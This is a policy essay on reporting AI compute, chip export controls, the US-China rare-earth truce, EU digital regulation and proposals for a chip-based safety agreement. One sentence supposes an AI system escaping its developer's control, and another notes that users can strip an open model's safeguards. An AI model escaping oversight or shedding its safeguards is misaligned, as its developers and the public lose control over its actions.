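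Many of the largest AI developers have their own data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves. Tax reporting has the same weakness when a client controls the trust company that is supposed to report his wealth. Egan and Heim suggest that their scheme might cover companies' internal use of compute, but they leave the details to further research.

Compute reports would be easier to check than bank reports. If a bank leaves out an account, a foreign tax authority usually has no other record of it, but AI chips come from a few manufacturers, which know how many they have sold and to whom. Trager and colleagues would make data centres account for every chip they buy, and recommend exploring a registry in which each chip has a unique number. A regulator could then ask why a company that bought 20,000 chips had reported using only 5,000. The method would miss smuggled chips and chips from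 manufacturers that refused to take part.

A regulator also learns less from a count of operations than from a bank balance. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that the total may be two to four times what the final run needs. A customer that used $10^{25}$ operations may have trained a model with only a quarter of them, or may not have trained one at all. Egan and Heim hope that the way a customer connects its chips, and perhaps the traffic between them, will help to distinguish training a model from using one. Some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see what the customer is doing, so the provider may have only these signs to go on.

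#### Chips already delivered

FATCA's tax applies to the next interest payment, but a data centre can keep using the chips it already has. Suppose an operator in Isla has 10,000 chips, each earning $20,000 a year, and must replace a quarter of them at the end of each year. One customer rents 1,000 of the chips and will leave if the operator reports it. If nobody takes that customer's place, reporting costs the operator $20 million a year.

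An operator that refuses to report loses nothing in the first year. In the second year it has 2,500 fewer chips and loses $50 million of revenue, and in the third it loses $100 million. An operator that plans to stay in business should therefore report. One that expects to close within a year, or expects Northland to change its policy by then, may prefer to refuse. The Trump administration's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule gives operators some reason to wait.

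A state can attach legal conditions to chips before they leave the country. Under the November 2026 rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the data centre that the licence requirement also covers later changes of use. The requirement still applies after export, but the United States has to detect the change of use to enforce it.

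Cloud services are more like dollar payments, because a provider can reduce or end a customer's access at any time and restore it just as quickly. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operate 18% of the projects by number but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects that reportedly involve AI.

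International law allows a state to regulate its own companies abroad, so the United States could order these operators to report their customers without first persuading the countries where they work. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the remainder, American law could cover

$$54\% + 0.48 \times 46\% \approx 76\%$$

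of the total. This is a very rough figure. It treats investment as a measure of computing capacity, and the data on projects end in the third quarter of 2024. The researchers could find no operator for projects worth 36% of the total, some of which may be American, and they probably missed many Chinese projects.

A host government could forbid American operators to hand over customers' details. The operators would then face a conflict between American reporting rules and local law, as foreign banks did before FATCA's intergovernmental agreements, and the United States could offer the host government a similar agreement. But a Malaysian company that runs its own data centre is not an American operator, so the United States would still need to use access to chips to make it report.

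#### Making the penalty fit

FATCA takes the same share of every covered payment, and a bank can end the penalty by registering. Northland could imitate this by issuing different kinds of licence. It might let an operator that files late replace old chips but not add more, and deny chips entirely to one that refuses to report. Northland could lift these restrictions when the operator complies, but the operator couldn't recover the years in which its competitors had better chips.

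Refusing chip licences also costs Northland more than imposing a withholding tax would. FATCA's tax goes to the US Treasury, whereas a refused licence costs a chip company a sale, and the company will lobby for exceptions. Congress wrote FATCA's penalty into law, but officials decide on chip licences case by case. A target therefore has more reason to doubt that Northland will carry out its threat. A statute that set the penalty in advance would make the threat more credible, and in the United States it would also remove some of the doubt about whether BIS has authority over computing services.

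#### Whose secret it is

Swiss banks sold secrecy to foreigners. When Switzerland gave up that secrecy, the banks lost business, but the information was of little use to Switzerland's rivals. A country such as Malaysia, which rents chips to foreign companies, is in a similar position. Its main worry is that customers will leave for a neighbour with looser rules, so it has less to fear if its neighbours have to report too. Russia reassured Cyprus in a similar way by imposing the same tax terms on other countries.

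Secrecy about compute protects a developer from its rivals. If a rival learns that the developer has just rented 50,000 chips for three months, it can guess the size of the developer's next model and roughly when it will appear. A government may also want to hide how much compute its armed forces use. Extending the reporting rule to every country doesn't remove these risks, because the reports are valuable to whoever receives them.

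Less detailed reports would reduce the problem. Developers could report ranges instead of exact figures, and only to their own regulator, which would tell other governments just that a project had passed the threshold. Trager and colleagues leave contact with companies to national regulators partly for this reason. But a government that receives only a summary has to trust the regulator that wrote it, and that regulator may be reluctant to expose one of its country's most important companies.

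The United States would also find it harder to avoid reciprocity than it has under FATCA. It gives its FATCA partners less information than it receives, and they have accepted this. If the United States hosts over half of the world's computing capacity, a compute-reporting regime that excluded American data centres would leave most of that capacity unreported. Malaysia could reasonably object to reporting on its own companies to Washington while learning nothing about American developers.

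#### From reports to limits

When the IRS learns about an American's account in Zurich, it can tax the owner under American law. Northland, by contrast, has no general right to act if it learns that a company from a third country is training a very large model in Isla. It could ask Isla to intervene or threaten to withhold more chips, but either would be a new demand.

A threat that gets an operator to report may be too weak to make it accept a limit. In the earlier example, refusing to report cost the operator $50 million in the second year, more than the $20 million it would lose by reporting. If Northland also wanted it to turn away half its customers, that would cost $100 million a year, so the operator would rather lose the chips, at least until the third year.

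A limit would also make the reports less reliable. A developer above the threshold loses some privacy under a pure reporting rule, but if it also needs permission to continue, it has a much stronger reason to split the project or hide behind another company. The operator has a reason to help because it loses the rent if the project stops, whereas a Swiss bank didn't have to pay its client's tax bill. Isla's government may resist even a simple reporting duty if it expects Northland to use the reports to decide whom to restrict next.

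Trager and colleagues would address this by having governments agree on the limits first. Developers of the largest models would need a licence from their national regulator, and data centres could not serve unlicensed developers of such models. Everyone would know in advance what a report might lead to. But governments would have to agree on what makes a project unacceptable, which is harder than agreeing on what to count.

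#### Residence and risk

Tax rules can usually settle where a taxpayer is resident, and other governments accept that a country may tax its residents. No similar test exists for whether a computing project is dangerous. Egan and Heim's possible signs of high risk include ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than leading models typically need. The first two may identify suspicious customers, but a respectable company with transparent owners could also build a dangerous model.

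Egan and Heim note that specialised models which need little compute already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and they would leave those models to other safeguards. Their scheme concentrates on developing models rather than running them. The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in November 2026 also covers running advanced models.

A regulator can use compute reports to find the large projects, but it would have to test the models to find out which ones are dangerous. Under Trager and colleagues' licensing plan, developers would describe their training methods and data before starting, and either the developers or outside experts would assess the risks. Banks could apply FATCA by looking for an American birthplace or address, but Isla's regulator would need people who could judge an AI model by standards that Northland accepted.

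### How far technology and inspections can help

A chip's location is the easiest thing to check. Nvidia has developed optional software that can estimate it. If operators had to use this software, it could reveal that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese company was renting a chip that stayed in Malaysia.

Checking what a chip has done is harder. Trager and colleagues point to a design in Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. An inspector could later check whether the snapshots matched the declared runs. Regulators would also have to track chip sales, because a developer could otherwise train on unmonitored chips.

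This would be a large improvement on tax reporting, where a foreign authority can't look inside the bank. But it is still a research proposal in 2026, and no government appears to require anything like it. Even if the technology worked, foreign buyers might distrust a chip that stored evidence for another government's inspectors.

Inspectors need no new technology to count chips and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. The International Civil Aviation Organization already audits national regulators, and FATF checks whether countries have the required laws and uses 11 defined outcomes to judge whether those laws work. No international body has comparable powers over AI data centres. Trager and colleagues propose one that would audit national regulators and could also inspect companies for smaller states that asked for help.

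Countries that host other people's chips might accept such visits in return for a steady supply of chips. Those with leading AI companies would worry that inspectors would learn too much. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to discover nuclear secrets. An AI inspector who only counted chips would learn much less, but would also not find out what the chips were being used for.

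## Pressure among the states that develop AI

The United States can press Malaysia to report on its data centres because Malaysia needs American chips. China needs them too, but American factories need Chinese minerals, and in 2025 China used that dependence to get a new American export rule suspended. The European Union has a large market and strict technology laws but few leading AI developers. The United States has pressed it to weaken those laws, which weakens the case that control of chips will spread stricter rules.

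### Who could press whom

About 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI is in the United States and China, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank CNAS. The research institute Epoch AI put the American share of computing power in GPU clusters at about three-quarters in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15%. Richardson and colleagues cite an American share of 54% for computing capacity in general, so the estimated share depends heavily on what researchers count.

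American companies also own chips in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

These shares can change quickly. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If that pace continues, a country that has 3% of the total and can't buy chips for a year will end the year with less than 1%, even if it keeps every chip it has.

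| Jurisdiction | What others need from it | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, cloud services, leading models, its market | Taiwanese chip factories, Dutch lithography machines, Chinese minerals |
| China | Rare earths and other minerals, manufactured goods | Advanced chips, memory, chipmaking machines |
| Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Chip factories, chipmaking machines, memory | American technology and military support |
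| Hosts such as Malaysia and the UAE | Sites and electricity, and in the UAE's case money | American chips |
| European Union | A large market | American chips, cloud services and models |

It is hard to imagine the Netherlands threatening the United States, though in principle it could stop ASML from supplying the factories that make Nvidia's chips. The two countries are allies, and each could stop the other's production because ASML's machines contain American parts. The United States already claims control over some of the machines because of those parts.

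Many governments are trying to reduce their dependence on foreign AI technology. CNAS (2026) counted 16 governments with national AI projects in 2023, and 67 countries and the European Union by mid-2026. However, Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that about 70% of the projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies still needs American chips.

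China has gone furthest in making its own AI chips, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028.

### The affiliates rule and the rare earths

Since August 2023, China has required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. Observers widely saw this as a response to American chip controls. In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of both metals, some very hard industrial materials, and antimony, which is used in weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's latest chip restrictions. In April 2025, after President Trump announced his worldwide tariffs,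 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets.

On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the affiliates rule. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often avoid American export restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by companies on the list.

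If two listed Chinese companies owned 30% and 25% of a German machine maker, an American supplier would need a licence to sell to it because their combined share would be 55%, even if the German company were not itself listed. If the two owners faced different restrictions, the stricter ones would apply. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains that a supplier that knew of a listed owner but not the size of its stake had to find out the size or apply for a licence.

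The rule applied worldwide, but China had the most to lose because so many listed companies are Chinese. In October it responded with new controls on rare earths, the equipment for processing them and battery materials. Some of these controls covered goods outside China, much as American law covers foreign-made chips. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) notes that China also had its own version of the affiliates rule.

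Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its October controls for about as long. China also suspended its mineral ban of December 2024. It kept the rare-earth licensing it had introduced in April, and the United States kept its controls on advanced chips.

In September 2026, the two governments extended the truce by only two months. On 9 November, BIS extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, and China did the same for its October controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China extended the suspension of the mineral ban separately on 24 November.

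| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended | Returns after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths and battery materials | Suspended | Suspension ends on 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended | Suspension ends on 27 January 2027 |
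| China's April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths, and its ban on mineral exports for US military use | In force | No end date |
| US controls on advanced chips, including chips rented abroad | In force | No end date |

Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that BIS has not changed the affiliates rule itself. The truce also limits American tariffs, and the 20% tariff on Chinese goods that the United States proposed in November is the most it allows, according to Report's *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks before the truce ends.

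### Why both sides prefer a suspension

Suppose Northland has a rule like the affiliates rule. It is worth $10 billion a year to Northland and costs Eastmark, an equally large country, $25 billion. Eastmark can respond by banning mineral exports, which would cost Northland $30 billion and Eastmark's own mines $5 billion. With both measures in force, Northland is $20 billion a year worse off than with neither, and Eastmark is $30 billion worse off.

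Northland would do best if it kept its rule and Eastmark didn't respond. But Eastmark can afford to lose $5 billion a year for some time if that might end a loss of $25 billion, so Northland has to take the ban seriously. In the earlier inequalities, retaliation raises $k$, the sender's cost of carrying out its threat, by $30 billion, far more than the $10 billion the sender gains.

Both countries could repeal their measures, but that would leave each exposed if the other changed its mind. Northland might need months to write a new rule, while Eastmark could restore its ban in a day. A suspension lets both restore their measures equally fast. It also makes the threats more credible, because the American rule returns if officials do nothing. Each side also knows that it can avoid the penalty by complying, at least until the next deadline.

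A suspension is easy to check, because exporters know at once whether they need a licence, but it's harder to tell whether officials are issuing licences at a normal pace. China can keep its promise to suspend the October controls while deciding slowly on applications under the April ones. In September 2026, almost a year into the truce, the two governments were still discussing American complaints about shortages of rare earths and other minerals, InfoCom reported.

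The trade also left the older disputes unresolved. Each government withdrew a measure it had introduced either as bargaining began or in retaliation, but the United States kept its chip controls and China kept its domestic rules. Counter-leverage of this kind seems better at stopping an escalation than at changing an established policy.

It didn't stop every new American measure, either. BIS issued its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Yet China extended the suspension of its mineral ban five days after the meeting. It may have decided that the truce mattered more than rented chips, or it may be saving its response for the January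 deadline.

Both sides may also lose leverage by using it. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research finding that American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier during the trade war of 2018–19. After that search, many will keep the new supplier even if relations improve. China is likewise reducing its dependence on American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering very few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it may buy under licence, because it wanted to develop its own. Threatening to withhold the H200 therefore gives the United States little leverage.

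### Whether disclosure could be part of the trade

The United States could offer to keep the affiliates rule suspended if China reported its largest computing projects, and China could ask for the same reports in return. If the deal failed, either government could restore its export controls but could not take back information it had already given. It would also be much harder to check that the reports were accurate than to check that a rule was still suspended.

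Chinese reports of computing capacity would have a particular weakness, because China would have to promise information that helps the United States enforce export controls China objects to. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. An honest report would include those chips, and American investigators could use it to work out how many had got through.

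Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry through international agreements, because the country can regulate that industry at home if it wants to. These are strong reasons to expect no general reporting treaty soon, though they apply less to a narrow exchange of information that doesn't involve access to the models.

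The two governments could start with a small exchange, such as quarterly counts of the training runs that passed an agreed size. If one stopped reporting, the other could stop too and would have lost little. They could tie the exchange to the truce's renewal, but then a quarrel over a training run could also cut off the supply of rare earths. A separate agreement would be safer, but there would be no penalty for breaking it.

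### What the US-China AI dialogue has produced

The United States and China already have a separate channel for talking about AI. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two sides also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both.

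The announcement left open which incidents would justify a message and what information each side would have to share. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

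The main result so far came from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, where, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Neither government put this in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements, but an unwritten promise about how armies make decisions is very hard to check. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November.

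The Americans have also been inconsistent about what they want. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump had said both leaders wanted regulations. He may have meant national rules, which would be consistent with rejecting global ones.

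No one has publicly attached a threat or a reward to any of this, so it isn't leverage. A government might still warn others about an AI system that had escaped its developer's control, since it would want to be warned too. It has much less reason to report an ordinary training run that gives it an advantage.

### American pressure on European rules

American demands on the European Union mostly concern two laws from 2022. The Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to address illegal content and other risks, and the Digital Markets Act limits how the biggest technology companies can treat their rivals and users. Most of the companies with the heaviest duties under these laws are American.

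Trump's August 2025 threat of tariffs and chip restrictions covered these kinds of regulation as well as digital taxes. That November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the United States could lower its steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU reconsidered its digital rules. The investigation into EU fines that Trump announced in July 2026 added to the pressure.

The EU has made some concessions. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it promised not to charge large internet companies fees for using European networks. But it has refused to repeal the two laws or exempt American companies from them. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The United States responded within weeks by banning Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country.

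The delay to the AI Act is harder to explain. The law's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 and, for AI built into products such as medical devices, to August 2028. The American government had criticised European AI regulation for months before the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025.

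The Commission's own explanation was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, and they were indeed late. In July 2025, European companies including Airbus and Mistral had asked for a two-year pause. Chatham House attributes the EU's wider retreat from safety to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about economic growth. It adds that France and Germany, citing competitiveness, had lobbied to weaken the Act's rules on large AI models before the law was finished.

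American pressure probably made the delay easier to agree on, but late standards and pressure from European companies would explain most of it on their own. The delay did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers and had applied since August 2025. If Washington had dictated the delay, it would probably have asked for relief from those duties.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, expect neither the United States nor the EU to impose its AI rules on the rest of the world, because other countries have too much at stake. They predict fragmented rules with occasional cooperation. The transatlantic dispute fits this prediction fairly well so far. The United States has won delays and small concessions, but the main European laws remain.

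### Why the EU hasn't used its Anti-Coercion Instrument

An American tariff meant to make the EU drop the Digital Services Act would closely match the definition of coercion in the EU's 2023 anti-coercion regulation. The EU doesn't appear to have used the regulation's procedure for responding to coercion.

The Commission first examines the foreign measure, normally for no more than four months. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, which represents the member states, to confirm the finding, normally within eight to ten weeks. The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires 55% of the member states representing 65% of the EU's population. The Commission then tries to negotiate an end to the pressure. If that fails, it can propose countermeasures, including tariffs, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on services, investment or intellectual property. Member states can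 still block the countermeasures in a committee.

Under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU could take six months to formally declare that it was facing coercion, whereas Canada gave up its digital services tax in two days. But the instrument requires only a qualified majority, so Ireland couldn't protect American technology companies with a veto, as it can over an EU digital tax. The instrument also lets the EU respond by restricting trade in services, where the United States sells more to Europe than it buys.

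The EU nearly used the instrument in January 2026, when Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland. French President Emmanuel Macron called for its use, but Trump withdrew the threat within days, before the EU took any formal step. The prospect of retaliation may have contributed to his decision, but so may his negotiations with NATO's secretary general and a fall in financial markets.

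Since then the EU has had more to lose from a confrontation. Its trade deal caps most American tariffs on its goods at 15%, and countermeasures could end that protection. European governments also depend on American weapons and intelligence to support Ukraine, and their companies run on American cloud services. In the earlier inequalities, $k$ is high for the EU, so the United States has good reason to doubt that the EU would impose countermeasures. An unused instrument can still deter, but only if the other side believes enough member states would vote to use it.

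### Could a chip coalition impose safety rules?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the most developed case for using chip sales to enforce AI safety. Belfield models his proposal on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries under international safeguards. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", members would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries whose AI regulation an international agency had certified.

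The concentrated supply of AI chips supports this proposal. Nuclear exporters have to monitor goods made by between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. All of these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement among five governments could be enough. Buyers also can't rely on stockpiles for long, because new chips soon make old ones obsolete. A government that failed certification could regain access by changing its rules, so the threat would be conditional on its regulation.

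Governments that regulate their own developers also have a reason to enforce such an agreement, because they won't want a "compute haven" to attract the business with looser rules. The larger EU members had the same reason to press Luxembourg over bank secrecy. Belfield proposes building the system gradually, starting with a chip registry that needs reports from only six companies, then adding audits, and only later banning sales to countries outside the agreement.

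He acknowledges that his agreement would encourage smuggling and could seem to divide privileged countries unfairly from the rest. China would probably stay outside it. He replies that existing export controls already have these problems, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips. His argument also assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. Lancieri and colleagues think access to good data may become the tighter constraint, which would make controlling chips matter less.

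The best argument against relying on this plan is that whoever controls the chips also decides what to demand in return for them. Belfield wrote in 2024, when an American executive order required developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and seven months later he was threatening to use the same supply chain to weaken regulation, by withholding chips from countries that regulated American technology companies too strictly.

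The current administration's conditions for access to chips have mostly concerned things other than safety. The UAE promised investment in the United States and stronger protection against diversion, and accepted limits on its cooperation with China. Under the November 2026 rule, foreign data centres must disclose who their customers are, but not whether anyone has tested the models those customers train.

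The United States may also refuse to accept the duties it asks of others, as it has with the Common Reporting Standard. It does accept some oversight. A June 2026 executive order set up government reviews of the most advanced models before release, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. But Washington can change or waive these national reviews, unlike inspections by an international agency.

An American exemption would leave little for the agreement to cover. According to Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in GPU clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%. If China stayed out, the agreement would cover about 85% of that power with the United States and about 10% without it. Congress could do far more than the agreement's other members by regulating American companies at home, without having to threaten anyone.

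Repeated use of this leverage may also push other countries towards less safe models. The US government published no criteria for the June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, so an ally that lost access couldn't tell what it had to change to regain it. The government restored foreign access to the more widely used model on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to the US ability to switch off GPS, which helped persuade Europe to build its own satellite navigation system despite its alliance with the United States.

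Few countries could build a leading AI model, but others can download one. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. In British and American government tests, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A government that loses access to an American model can therefore switch to a fairly capable substitute, but users can remove that substitute's safeguards.

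The other chip-producing countries are best placed to prevent an American exemption. The agreement would need Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese export controls, so those governments could refuse to join unless American developers accepted the same inspections. They would have to insist on this before the agreement began, because afterwards their own companies would depend on it for access to customers. But they rely on the United States for military support, which would make bargaining harder, and none of them appears to have tried.
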